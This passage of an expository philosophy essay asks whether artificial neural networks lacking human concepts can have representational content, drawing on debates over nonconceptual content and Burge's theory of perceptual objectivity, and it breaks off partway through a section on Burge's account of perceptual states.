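# Whether artificial systems without human concepts can have representational content

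## What does it mean to say that a system represents something?

A map represents a coastline, a sentence represents a state of affairs, and most cognitive scientists hold that states of an animal's brain represent its surroundings. Each of these is about something else and can represent it accurately or inaccurately. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. The term, which Franz Brentano revived in 1874, does not refer here to acting on purpose. A state's representational content is what the state is about and how it presents that thing as being.

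Adult humans think about the world with concepts. Many philosophers hold that animals and infants perceive the world without them, and Tyler Burge has given the most detailed account of how. Machine-learning systems are programs that acquire their abilities from data, and engineers routinely describe the systems' internal states as representations. Whether these states have content in the philosophers' sense depends on what content requires, which is not settled. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls the continued lack of an agreed answer surprising. Sprevak and Fallon (2026), in *Intro to the Symposium*, find a marked lack of agreement about the word "representation" across psychology, neuroscience and AI.

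### A mistake about a scorpion

A camper shakes a plastic scorpion out of her boot, sees it as a real one and jumps back. Light from the toy causes her visual state, and the state has the same effects in her brain as it would if the scorpion were real, but it is wrong. It can be wrong only because it presents the thing on the floor as a scorpion. A state's accuracy conditions (Burge calls them "veridicality conditions") are how the world must be for the state to be correct. Her state is correct only if there is a real scorpion on the floor.

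Error matters so much to philosophers because it shows that a state's content can differ from its cause. Suppose a state were simply about whatever causes it. The toy caused the camper's state, so the content would have to be "a scorpion or a plastic scorpion", and she would have made no mistake. The same reasoning would rule out every other error. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains it with the example of someone who mistakes a small fox for a cat. Appealing to correlation doesn't solve the problem, because a state that makes it probable that a scorpion is present makes it even more probable that a scorpion or a toy is present. Brain states also usually correlate most strongly with other brain states, and few would accept that they are about those. For reasons like these, many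 philosophers will not count anything as a representation unless it can misrepresent.

Content is also meant to explain behaviour. Shea points out that we explain successful behaviour by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation. The camper jumped because she thought there was a scorpion, and the jump was wasted because there wasn't one. This is odd, since whether a live scorpion was there made no difference to how one set of her neurons acted on the next.

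In this example, her vision by itself may have represented only a small dark object with a curled tail, a little way off. All of that is true of the toy, so the mistake would lie in the judgement she based on what she saw. We therefore have to specify which of a system's states has which content before we can say that the system got something wrong.

The camper's visual state is also a physical pattern of firing in nerve cells, which is the vehicle of the content. The pattern is located in her skull and lasts for a fraction of a second, and it has no tail even if it represents one. People who study the inner workings of neural networks often blur this distinction between vehicle and content, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) show in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They use the word "feature" sometimes for a component of the network and sometimes for a property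 of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Separating the two meanings allows researchers to investigate what a network represents and which of its parts do the representing as different questions.

The toy caused her visual state through light that reflected off the plastic, entered her eye and fell on her retina. The pattern of light on the retina is the proximal stimulus, and the toy is the distal stimulus. Her state was about the thing on the floor, and a theory of content has to explain why it was not about the light. For an image-recognition system the proximal stimulus is a grid of pixel values, and for a language model it is a string of text. Much of the dispute over machines concerns whether anything inside either system is about something beyond the pixels or the text.

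The word "scorpion" is about scorpions because people use it to think about them, so its content is derived. Thoughts cannot all get their content this way. If the camper's thought got its content from an interpreter's thought, we would still have to explain where the interpreter's thought got its own. Shea concludes that some states must have content that derives from nothing else, which is called original content. Tree rings are an example of something without original content in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A forester can read a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree reads them.

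Philosophers distinguish personal states, which belong to the whole individual, from subpersonal states, which belong to its parts. The camper's perception of a scorpion is a personal state. Vision scientists also describe early stages of her visual system, which respond to edges and contrast, as representing things, but these states are subpersonal and she has no access to them. Evidence that a part has content is not yet evidence that the whole individual does. With an artificial network, it is often unclear what the whole individual would be: the trained program, one running copy, or a robot that contains it.

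### Concepts and nonconceptual content

A concept is a component of thought that a thinker can recombine with others and use when nothing present prompts it. The camper has the concept of a scorpion if, back home, she can wonder whether there are scorpions in Norway. In 1982, Gareth Evans stated the recombination requirement precisely as the generality constraint. If a system can represent that *a* is F and that *b* is G, it must also be able to represent that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, someone who can think that the boot is wet and the towel is torn can also think that the boot is torn. Many theorists take meeting this constraint as sufficient for having concepts, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, although what concepts are remains much disputed.

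Nonconceptual content is content that a system's state can have even if the system lacks the concepts needed to specify it. For example, an infant reaching for a rattle seems to see how far away it is and which way it curves. A psychologist describing what the infant sees uses the concepts of distance and curvature, but the infant presumably has neither concept.

Some philosophers reject this description of the infant. They accept what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) calls the conceptual constraint, which allows us to specify the content of a subject's state only with concepts that the subject has. The constraint is attractive for beliefs. A description in terms of particle physics would misstate someone's belief that the car is in the driveway, even if the particles make the belief true. Two ideas support the constraint. The first is that a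 specification of content should be faithful to how the subject apprehends the world, and the second is that how a subject apprehends the world depends on its concepts. Defenders of nonconceptual content usually keep the first idea and deny the second.

Philosophers can mean two different things by "nonconceptual content", as Riki Heck pointed out in 2000. On the "content view", perception has a different kind of content from belief. The "state view" claims only that one can perceive something without having the concepts needed to believe it, so perception and belief may still have the same kind of content. The usual argument for nonconceptual content is that a creature perceives something for which it lacks the concept. By itself, that supports only the state view.

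José Luis Bermúdez and Josefa Toribio doubt that perceptual states can be independent of concepts unless their content differs in kind from that of beliefs. Bermúdez asks why perceptual states should be independent of concepts when beliefs are not, and thinks the natural explanation is that their contents differ. Toribio argues that if a specification of content must be faithful to how a creature apprehends the world, then a creature with no concepts cannot have states with conceptual content. This dispute is unresolved, but the case of machines doesn't depend on it. If a network's states can be accurate or inaccurate and the network lacks the relevant concepts, it has content without concepts, whether or not that content is of a special kind.

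### What an artificial neural network is

An artificial neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The network has many units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. It then passes on the total after a simple adjustment, such as replacing a negative total with zero. A unit with weights 1, −2 and 4 that receives 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 computes 0.2 − 1.8 + 2.0 and passes on 0.4. The number a unit passes on is called its activation. Activations change with every input, but the weights normally stay fixed after training. If anything in a network corresponds to the camper's passing visual state, it is a pattern of activations.

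A new network has random weights and produces useless outputs until training adjusts the weights. For an image classifier, people supply labelled photographs, and a loss function expresses the gap between the network's output and the right label as a single number, the loss. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all these changes at once, and repeats this with more examples, often millions of times. Nobody writes a rule for recognising, say, scorpions. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) concludes that a theory of content must be able to find content that no one put there, because designers deliberately do not start such a network off with a system of representations.

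Language models, the systems behind chatbots, work on text that a program has split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training lowers this loss, which pushes the model towards giving high probabilities to what people wrote. At this stage, the loss compares the model's output only with more text. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples for a particular job, such as answering questions.

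### Representation in the engineering sense

Machine-learning researchers use the word "representation" constantly. In 2015, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton described deep learning as a family of representation-learning methods. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) treats their description as typical. According to Landau and Keren, "representation" in this sense covers any form in which a model encodes data internally so that it can compute with them. For example, the early layers of an image classifier may come to respond to edges and the later ones to parts of objects.

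Some researchers use "representation" even more loosely, for any pattern of activations between input and output. By that standard, even an untrained network with random weights has many representations. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses the term "statistical encoding" for states that compress regularities in the data, such as weights, activations and embeddings (the lists of numbers that a network uses in place of words or other items). It distinguishes these from representation that has content.

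The engineering notion of representation does not settle what an internal pattern is about, so it cannot settle whether the pattern is wrong. Suppose that after training, a group of units in an image classifier becomes highly active for photographs of scorpions. The same units become active for the plastic scorpion, and the classifier outputs "scorpion". The output is wrong by the standard of the people who chose the labels. The internal pattern is also wrong if it is about scorpions, but it is correct if it is about dark shapes with curled tails, even if the people who trained the network wanted something else. Engineers don't have to decide between these readings, because an encoding that helps with the task is good enough for their purposes.

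In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which large networks come to have similar representations because they all approximate one underlying reality. Their evidence came from a measure called kernel alignment. For each of two networks, one records how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs in a set, then checks whether the two sets of similarities match. Landau and Keren object that a match shows only that the networks organise their inputs alike, not what any state in either network is about or what would count as that state being in error. They also report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for chance matches, which become more common as models grow, and that many of the alignment effects then disappeared, though some local agreement remained.

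None of this shows that networks lack content. Williams and colleagues suspect that researchers use the word "representation" because they assume that activations encode information which the network uses, and that is close to what philosophers mean. By contrast, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster hold, in Sprevak and Fallon's summary, that AI's concept of representation differs fundamentally from that of cognitive science in its treatment of content, misrepresentation and use. Both sides could be right about some cases. A pattern of activations can be a learned encoding and also have accuracy conditions, but being a learned encoding isn't enough to show that it has them.

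### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether a machine "really" represents the world may be asking whether its states have content, or whether it has concepts, understands anything, or is conscious. These questions can have different answers. The infant with the rattle plausibly has content without the concepts. A state in early visual cortex may have the content that there is an edge at a certain place, though nobody supposes that it understands edges. In Shea's example, the mind of someone walking down a street tracks the path and the people on it and adjusts the walker's gait, largely without consciousness. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) also lists representation, reasoning and consciousness as separate topics.

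Some philosophers would not separate content from consciousness, because they think all original content depends on conscious experience. Shea does not rule that out, but he sets consciousness aside because the content of unconscious states is hard enough to explain. Only content and concepts are at issue here, and if a machine had both, it would not follow that it understands or feels anything.

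The main criteria for content are these:

- Conceptualists hold that a subject's state can represent the world only if the subject has the concepts needed to specify what it represents.
- Burge holds that perceptual representation begins with perceptual constancies, capacities to represent a thing or property as the same while the proximal stimulation varies widely.
- Teleosemantic theories tie content to what a state has the function of doing, and usually trace that function to a selection history of evolution, learning or, possibly, training.
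- On structural-correspondence theories, a set of internal states represents a domain when relations among the states match relations among the things in it, and most versions add that the system must make use of the match.
- A normative criterion grants content of its own only to a system that is answerable for getting things right, and not merely open to correction by its users.
- Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett attribute content wherever treating a system as having beliefs and desires picks out real patterns in its behaviour.

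## Does representing the world require concepts?

Conceptualists hold that representing the world requires concepts. If they are right, a machine without concepts has no states that represent anything, even if it sorts photographs well. Several influential twentieth-century philosophers defended versions of this view, and Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) examines four of them at length: P. F. Strawson, W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson and Gareth Evans. Burge thinks they share one mistake, but his readings are sometimes contentious, which matters most for Davidson and Evans.

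### Four arguments that perception depends on thought

Strawson's argument is about representing particular things. Suppose the camper looks at her left boot, turns to the stove and looks back. To represent that particular boot, she has to distinguish it from everything else, including another boot exactly like it. As Burge reads him, Strawson holds that she can do this only if she has criteria for telling when she has met the same thing again. These criteria are general principles about how a body can exist continuously in space and count as one body over time. Using them requires understanding general propositions, so a creature that can't think in propositions can't represent the boot.

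The doubtful premise is that singling a thing out requires criteria. Burge objects that Strawson never considers the simpler possibility that the camper singles out the boot just by seeing it. Her thoughts about the boot would then rely on her perception, not the other way around.

Quine reached a similar conclusion by way of language. His slogan "no entity without identity" meant that to represent an object of some kind, an individual must be able to represent what makes objects of that kind the same or different. He thought that this takes plurals, pronouns, negation, a way of saying "is the same as", and quantifiers such as "every" and "some", and that only speakers of a language have these. Behaviour can't replace them, because a creature that responds to rabbits is also responding to patterns of light, to brief stages in a rabbit's life and to rabbit parts still attached to the rabbit,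 and the same responses fit all of these candidates.

Burge replies that biology rules out most of the rival candidates for what a perceptual state represents. In an interview, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), he argues that animals probably perceive the same general sorts of things that figure in explanations of how they eat, mate and find their way around. Attached rabbit parts don't figure in those explanations. He adds that this excludes whole categories of candidates without settling what any particular state represents. Quine had part of this answer himself. A review of Burge's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Quine credited animals with innate standards of similarity and thought natural selection explained why those standards fit the world. A vision network doesn't eat or mate, and has no ancestors that did, so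 Burge's reply doesn't automatically apply to it.

The first of Davidson's two arguments is that representing an objective world requires a concept of objectivity, which he tied closely to the concept of a belief being true. Anyone who has that concept also has the concept of belief, and has beliefs about beliefs. The camper meets this requirement because she can think that she was wrong about the scorpion, but an infant presumably doesn't. The argument confuses being wrong with knowing what it is to be wrong. It is hard to see why something whose states can be wrong must also have the concept of a mistake.

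Davidson's second argument concerns why a thought about a boot is about the boot and not about something nearer in the chain of causes. He answers with triangulation: when two creatures react to the same thing and to each other's reactions, their thoughts are about the distal cause they share. Burge takes this to mean that nobody can represent anything unless another person actually interprets their speech. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews rejects this reading, since Davidson described triangulation as a "prelinguistic, precognitive situation" that thought and language both need. On the better reading, triangulation requires a second creature but not language. Davidson still holds that a creature acquires perceptual content and language together, so on his view infants and animals have neither.

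Evans fits awkwardly in this group because he introduced the notion of nonconceptual content into analytic philosophy. He held that the senses produce states that carry information about objects and whose content does not depend on concepts. But he also held that such a state becomes a perceptual experience only when it feeds into a system that thinks, applies concepts and reasons. Burge argues that this view rests on two unstated premises, that perception must be conscious and that only creatures capable of propositional thought are conscious. He rejects both. Even if Evans is right, a system without concepts could have states that carry nonconceptual information about its surroundings, though it could not have perceptual experiences.

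### Burge's diagnosis

Burge calls the shared mistake Individual Representationalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, this view holds that a normally working perceptual system and its usual causal relations to the environment are not enough to represent the world. On this view, the individual must also represent, in some way, the conditions that make objective representation possible. For Strawson, these include the criteria of sameness and the spatial framework in which things are located. Davidson includes the difference between true and false belief.

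Bertrand Russell held an older version of the view, in which people construct the physical world from sense data, private mental items such as patches of colour. Burge opposes this version too, because it also implies that individuals must do intellectual work before they can represent any physical object.

Burge objects to both versions that operating according to a principle is different from representing it. The planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws, but the solar system does not represent those laws. Similarly, a visual system can operate on the principle that bodies are continuous and cohesive even though neither the system nor its owner represents that principle. If he is right, Strawson, Quine and Davidson wrongly assume that a perceiver must know what only has to be true for perception to succeed. In his own account of perception, which comes later, Burge tries to explain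 what the system has to do instead.

This diagnosis is persuasive as a criticism of theories of perception. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls Burge's criticism of the whole tradition devastating, but says he repeatedly exaggerates how much his opponents' views differ from his own. For example, Strawson defined a "solipsistic consciousness" as one that has no use for the distinction between itself and what is not itself. Burge reads the term in the ordinary sense of "solipsist", which makes Strawson's claim about such creatures look much stronger than it was.

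The best reply on behalf of Evans is that his theory was about thought, not perception. Coliva (2012), in *Critical notice of Tyler Burge Origins of Objectivity*, argues that Evans's demanding conditions, including the generality constraint, apply to thoughts about particular things. Evans could agree that a creature perceives a particular boot just by discriminating it from its surroundings, and deny only that this is enough for thinking about the boot. Coliva also finds Burge's alternative sketchy. Burge says that the perceptual way of presenting a thing can enter directly into propositional thought, but he describes perceptual content as something like a map, and it isn't clear how a map could be part of a proposition. These points about thought are fair, but they don't help a conceptualist about content, because they leave room for perception to represent particulars before any thinking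 begins.

### Content and the giving of reasons

John McDowell's argument is harder to fit to Burge's diagnosis, since it starts from the fact that we treat what we see as a reason for what we believe, not from what a perceiver must know about objectivity. It draws on Wilfrid Sellars's attack, in the 1950s, on what he called the Myth of the Given, the idea that the senses give us something which owes nothing to our concepts and can nevertheless justify our beliefs. Sellars thought that nothing could meet both conditions. In his view, to credit someone with knowledge is to place them in a "space of reasons", where they can justify what they say, and a bare sensation does not belong in that space.

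McDowell argues in *Mind and World* (1994) that perceptual experiences have conceptual content, because they give us reasons for beliefs and one state can be a reason for another only if both have conceptual content. He accepts the consequence that no subject could have experiences of colour without a background of understanding that lets judgements about colour fit into her view of the world. Hilary Putnam writes in *Naturalism, Realism, and Normativity* that he now finds this claim mysterious and no longer understands how he could have seen it otherwise.

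Sellars himself drew a different conclusion about experience. *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness* (deVries 2011) explains that Sellars analysed perceptual experience into a sensory component and a conceptual one, and that McDowell attacks this analysis. Sellars can therefore allow that an infant has sensations without concepts, but these sensations wouldn't be reasons for anything.

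Both premises of McDowell's argument can be questioned, especially the second. Some philosophers reply that a content can be consistent with a belief, or make it more probable, without containing any concepts. Christopher Peacocke argues more specifically that part of having the concept of a square is being disposed to apply it when something looks square in a certain nonconceptual way. Given that she has this concept, someone who judges that a tile is square because it looks that way is judging rationally. Bill Brewer objects that she must also recognize her experience as a reason, and he thinks only conceptual content would explain how she does.

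Even if Brewer is right, the argument applies only to experiences that justify beliefs. McDowell's two premises don't show that the states of a creature without beliefs can't be accurate or inaccurate. To show that, he needs the further claim that a state has content only if it could be a reason, which is close to what he set out to prove.

### Seeing more shades than one has concepts for

Evans asked whether we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. Someone might see that two paint chips differ slightly but have only the concept "red" for both. Her experience presents each chip as having its exact shade, so if she lacks concepts of those shades, her experience has content that her concepts don't capture. Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, counts Evans, Fred Dretske, Michael Tye and himself among those who accept that experience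 has nonconceptual content, and McDowell and Brewer among those who don't.

McDowell replies that the perceiver does have a concept of each shade, which she can express by looking at a chip and thinking "that shade". The concept is as fine-grained as the experience because the chip supplies the detail. When she goes on to judge that the chip is red, the only change is that she uses a less specific concept.

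Much depends on what counts as having a concept. Sean Kelly argues that a concept must be usable when its object is gone, so a person who has a concept of a shade must be able to recognise that shade later. But people can see finer differences in colour than they can remember. A person may see the difference between two chips side by side, yet be unable to tell which one she is looking at when shown one of them moments later. If Kelly's requirement holds, she never had a concept of either shade. Brewer relaxes the requirement, and Philippe Chuard argues that no version of it is necessary. Both positions make it easier to have a concept, and so make conceptualism less demanding.

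Another objection is that a person can think "that shade" because she sees the shade, so it seems the seeing can't consist in having the thought. Brewer answers that his account doesn't treat either as an earlier cause of the other, because on his view seeing the shade just is having a content that includes "that shade". Learning raises a related problem, because if children acquire the concept of red by seeing red things, they must be able to see red before they have the concept. Adina Roskies argues that anyone who denies that they can has to treat a great many such concepts as innate.

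Kelly (2001), in *The Non-conceptual Content of Perceptual Experience*, accepts nonconceptual content but thinks its defenders rely too much on the fine grain of experience. His better example is a wall partly in sunlight. Someone sees that the whole wall is the same colour, but the lit part still looks different from the shaded part. The phrase "that colour" picks out the same colour in both places, so it can't capture the difference. Peacocke, who also defends nonconceptual content, doubts this argument because concepts of lighting might capture the difference.

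The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a limit to McDowell's whole strategy. Even if people have a concept for every shade they can see, this only removes an objection to conceptualism. To support conceptualism, one would have to show that nobody could see a shade without having the concept of it. The fineness-of-grain argument against conceptualism is also limited. It concerns people who have many concepts but whose experience is more detailed than those concepts can capture, so it does not show that a system with no concepts at all could have states with content, which is the question for a machine that lacks them.

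Peacocke uses the name "Autonomy Thesis" for the claim that a creature can have nonconceptual content without having any concepts. He argued against it in 1992. José Luis Bermúdez replied that we need nonconceptual content to explain how creatures without language behave, and by 2002 Peacocke had changed his mind.

### Infants and animals

Bermúdez's reply draws on what Peacocke now considers the most important reason for accepting nonconceptual content. Infants and many animals seem to see much of what we see. Since infants develop into adults and animals share ancestors with us, it would be surprising if seeing a brown tree against green grass were altogether different for them. If they have no concepts, the content of their perception is nonconceptual.

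In one experiment, Renée Baillargeon showed infants a screen that rotated through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. She then placed an object behind the screen. When the screen appeared to pass through the object's location, the infants became interested again. The natural explanation is that they represented the hidden object as still there and expected it to stop the screen.

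This explanation attributes content to infants but leaves open whether that content is conceptual. Elizabeth Spelke explains results like these by proposing that infants have an early concept of an object, which they use in primitive physical reasoning. Others reply that the infants' capacity works only in one domain. On their view, infants can't freely combine what they represent about hidden objects with everything else they represent, so they fail the generality constraint and have no concept of an object. The experiment can't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the result and differ over what a concept is.

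A definition of concept possession can be very undemanding. Suppose that having the concept of a scorpion only means being able to tell scorpions from other things and respond to them suitably. Then any animal that can do this has the concept, and conceptualists could accept that animals perceive. They would also have to take seriously the idea that an image classifier has the concept, since it can tell scorpions from other things in photographs. Conceptualism excludes animals and simple networks only if having concepts requires more than discrimination, such as the ability to recombine them or to give reasons. McDowell takes a demanding view that ties concepts to the ability to justify one's judgements, and so to language.

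A conceptualist can also try to explain the behaviour without attributing any content to the infant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the argument from infants and animals depends on their behaviour having no adequate non-psychological explanation. No one has yet adequately explained the drawbridge result without mentioning what the infants expected, but that could change.

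### Content in the parts of a visual system

Subpersonal states are a further difficulty for conceptualists. In the vision scientist David Marr's theory, an early stage of vision represents "zero-crossings", which mark places where the image's brightness changes sharply. Ordinary perceivers have never heard of zero-crossings, and these states don't interact with their beliefs, so their concepts seem to have no bearing on the states' content. Noam Chomsky's followers similarly claim that speakers represent rules of grammar that only a linguist could state.

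McDowell replies that this content isn't real. He thinks only a whole perceiver represents the world. The parts of a visual system behave *as if* they did, and it is useful for scientists to talk that way. John Searle reached a similar conclusion. If they are right, the success of vision science does not show that there is content without concepts. The same argument might apply to engineers' talk about what neural networks represent.

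Burge regards the "as if" reply as philosophers overruling a mature science. In Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, he says that perceptual psychology uses representational content in its most basic explanations of how we perceive accurately and when we fall into illusion. On his view, a notion that explains this much needs no vindication from philosophy or biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that the "as if" reply contradicts scientific practice.

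But scientists often use "representation" for states that have no accuracy conditions, as Coliva observes and Burge acknowledges. Burge therefore has to separate the cases where content helps explain something from those where it doesn't, and the science may not support every distinction he makes. Researchers' use of the word is weak evidence against the "as if" reading. An explanation would count against that reading if it failed once we removed the content and left only the causes. Burge thinks vision science contains many such explanations. We would need separate evidence that the study of neural networks contains any.

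### Müller's argument that vision needs nonconceptual content

The arguments so far aim to show that nonconceptual content is possible or that it exists. Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, argues that vision would be impossible without it. A process is encapsulated if the perceiver's beliefs can't influence it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has measured them.

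Müller begins by describing a machine in which light passes through a lens and strikes an array of sensors, which produce a string of bits. People can interpret the bits as standing for a scene, but Müller asks what could make them stand for anything to the machine. He borrows a reply from Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. Connecting the room to a camera would not help the man, because the camera's output would just be more symbols he does not understand.

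Human infants solve the same problem when they learn to see, and Müller asks what must already be in place for them to do so. He proposes three things: a will to learn about an outside world, an awareness of which input comes from which sense, and structure in the input that lets the infant pick out objects and identify them again. He gives an argument only for the third. He says the senses must deliver something already laid out in space, with edges and areas, like the picture on a badly tuned television. A coded signal wouldn't be enough, because the infant would need to know something about the world to decode it.

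The processes that produce this layout must therefore be innate. They follow rules such as grouping elements that lie close together and assuming that objects are continuous, which Müller treats as tools rather than knowledge. The processes are encapsulated, at least initially, and their output is nonconceptual because the infant needs it to acquire concepts. Müller says this output also has correctness conditions, since it presents the world as being a certain way.

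The most convincing step in the argument is that concepts acquired through seeing can't be what makes seeing possible. The step from innate to encapsulated is weaker because, as Jerry Fodor pointed out, a general-purpose learning mechanism could contain a great deal of innate knowledge without being sealed off from the rest of the mind. Müller himself allows that a person's concepts might influence the process once she has them.

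In later work with Athanassios Raftopoulos, he went further and argued that this kind of insulation is both necessary and sufficient for nonconceptual content. An experiment with bananas suggests that insulation isn't necessary. Thorsten Hansen and colleagues asked people to adjust a picture of a banana until it looked grey, and they made it slightly blue. When the banana was actually grey, it still looked yellowish to them, apparently because they knew what colour bananas are. Fiona Macpherson argues that someone who had never heard of bananas could have the same experience of a yellowish shape, so having the experience doesn't require the knowledge that helped to cause it.

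Applied to machines, the argument gives at most a necessary condition. It also predates the neural networks that now dominate machine vision. But an image classifier can start from random weights and learn to distinguish kinds of object, with little built in beyond the arrangement of its units, so perhaps object-identifying structure does not have to be innate. Müller could answer that the classifier sorts images without seeing anything, because its states still mean nothing to it. That answer requires more than accuracy conditions. He was asking how a visual experience can arise, and a state might represent an edge without meaning anything to anyone.

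### What each answer implies for machines

If conceptualism is true, a system without concepts can't represent the world. A machine might have concepts, though, and conceptualists would set it different tests. Strawson would ask whether it can apply general principles to reidentify things in a single spatial framework. Quine would ask whether it has a command of plurals, identity and quantifiers. Davidson would require a concept of belief and a partner who reacts to the same things, and McDowell would require an ability to give reasons.

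A simple image classifier fails all of these tests. A language model is a harder case because it produces sentences that contain quantifiers and sentences about beliefs and reasons. Whether it passes depends on whether producing such sentences amounts to having the concepts. It is also not obvious that text alone supplies the shared stimulus Davidson requires.

Rejecting conceptualism means accepting that something without concepts could have states with content. This removes one reason for denying content to a network, but it does not give a reason for attributing content, because tree rings lack concepts too. The argument from infants and animals relies on their being related to us and developing as we do. Networks share neither feature, so the argument does not by itself extend to them.

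Someone can also agree with Burge about concepts but propose a different requirement, as *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* does with conscious perception. The paper considers people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual part of the brain and can guess the colour of an object that they report not seeing. Ordinary perceivers can show which property they mean by "red" by pointing to it, but people with blindsight can't, because nothing seems to them to be there. The paper concludes that there is a case for thinking that consciousness gives perception a distinctive hold on the world. Even if it does, a machine without consciousness would at most lack that special kind of content, and Burge holds that unconscious perception also represents the world.

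Showing that a network represents anything requires a condition that infants and animals meet but tree rings do not. Burge proposes that a system begins to represent the world when it has perceptual constancies.

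## How can perception be objective without concepts?

Perception is objective, in Burge's sense, if it represents things in the physical world as they are apart from the perceiver's own stimulation. A creature can do this without any idea of an objective world. Its visual system only has to separate what belongs to the surroundings from what is peculiar to the light now reaching its eyes. Burge calls this separation objectification. He gives his full account in *Origins of Objectivity* and a shorter version in the lecture *Origins of Perception* (2010), which Barcellos (2026) translated into Portuguese as *Tradução do original “Origins of Perception”*.

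### The underdetermination problem

Light from a scene forms a flat pattern on the retina. Geometry determines which pattern a given scene produces, but many scenes would produce the same pattern, so geometry alone can't determine which of them did. Burge calls this the underdetermination problem and regards it as the central problem of the science of vision. Hermann von Helmholtz formulated it in the nineteenth century.

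Suppose the camper looks across a field at a square board. The angle the board takes up in her view, its visual angle, is 2 arctan(*S*/2*D*), where *S* is its width and *D* its distance. A 1 m board at 10 m, a 2 m board at 20 m and a 10 cm card at 1 m all have the same visual angle, 2 arctan(0.05), or about 5.7 degrees. The angle therefore fixes the ratio of size to distance, here about one to ten, but not the size or the distance itself.

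A cue to distance removes the ambiguity. On level ground, the further away a board stands, the closer its lower edge appears to the horizon. If the camper's eyes are 1.6 m above the ground, the lower edge of a board 10 m away is arctan(1.6/10), or about 9.1 degrees, below the horizon. At 20 m it is about 4.6 degrees below. A visual system that responds correctly to both this angle and the angle spanned by the board's width can arrive at a width of 1 m for the nearer board and 2 m for the further one.

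The same processing can go wrong. Suppose someone hangs the 1 m board from thin wires, 10 m away, with its lower edge 0.8 m above the ground. That edge now appears 4.6 degrees below the horizon, where it would be if the board were standing on the ground 20 m away. If the camper can't see the wires and has no other cue, the board looks to her like a 2 m board 20 m away.

| Actual board | Visual angle | Lower edge below horizon | Distance the cue indicates | Width she sees it as having |
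|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m wide, 10 m away, on the ground | 5.7° | 9.1° | 10 m | 1 m |
| 2 m wide, 20 m away, on the ground | 5.7° | 4.6° | 20 m | 2 m |
| 1 m wide, 10 m away, hanging 0.8 m up | 5.7° | 4.6° | 20 m | 2 m (wrong) |

The example is simplified, since real visual systems combine many cues. But as in the example, illusions arise when an unusual cause produces stimulation that normally has a different cause. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions the Ames room, which has a slanted back wall but looks rectangular through a peephole. Two people of the same height standing at different distances seem equally far away, so the nearer one looks like a giant.

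### Formation principles

The visual system goes through a series of rapid, unconscious changes of state between the arrival of light on the retina and the perception of a board. Burge calls the regularities in these changes formation principles. In the example, they link the two angles to a distance and a width, and the result is correct when objects rest on level ground. They therefore favour one possible cause of the stimulation over all the others.

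Adams and Maher point out in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* that these principles succeed because perceivers live in particular kinds of environment and move through them in particular ways. Few table-like objects constantly change shape, for example, so a visual system can do well even though it never interprets what it sees as one that does. Burge sometimes compares the process to filtering, but Adams and Maher warn against taking this literally. An air filter receives the particles it blocks, whereas a visual system never receives a list of possible scenes from which it removes the unlikely ones.

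Burge holds that operating according to these principles does not involve representing them. One reason he gives, in the lecture that Barcellos translated, is that many perceivers lack the means to represent them. The principles refer to perceptual states and mathematical relations. Perceptual states are about things like boards and boots, and a simple animal need not have any other mental states that are about mathematics.

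Each principle also has a narrow use, so the processing that deals with size does not help with colour. This processing is also largely encapsulated, so the camper could learn about the wires and still see the board as large. Burge therefore thinks the process does not depend on general reasoning, although its result is an estimate of something beyond the evidence.

### What a perceptual state contains

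Burge thinks every perceptual state has one element that singles out a particular thing and another that attributes something to it, such as a shape, colour or position. He writes the general form of such a state as "this F". The camper's state singles out one board and attributes squareness, a size and a distance to it. We specify the size in metres, but neither she nor a bee needs the concept of a metre to see it.

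A state of this form can fail in two ways. When the board hangs from wires, the camper's state singles it out but attributes the wrong size to it. If stray light made her seem to see a board where there was none, her state would single out nothing, so none of its attributions could be accurate of anything. Burge adds that a perceiver can be wrong about most of a thing's properties and still perceive it, but not about all of them. For instance, a perceiver can see a body only if something is there that holds together as one connected thing.

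The attributing element also presents a property in a particular way. Someone can see a plate as circular from straight above or from an angle. Burge treats these as different perceptual states that attribute the same shape. Similarly, a blurred view of a tree does not present the tree as having blurred edges. He therefore rejects theories on which perception is simply a relation between a perceiver and a thing, with no content.

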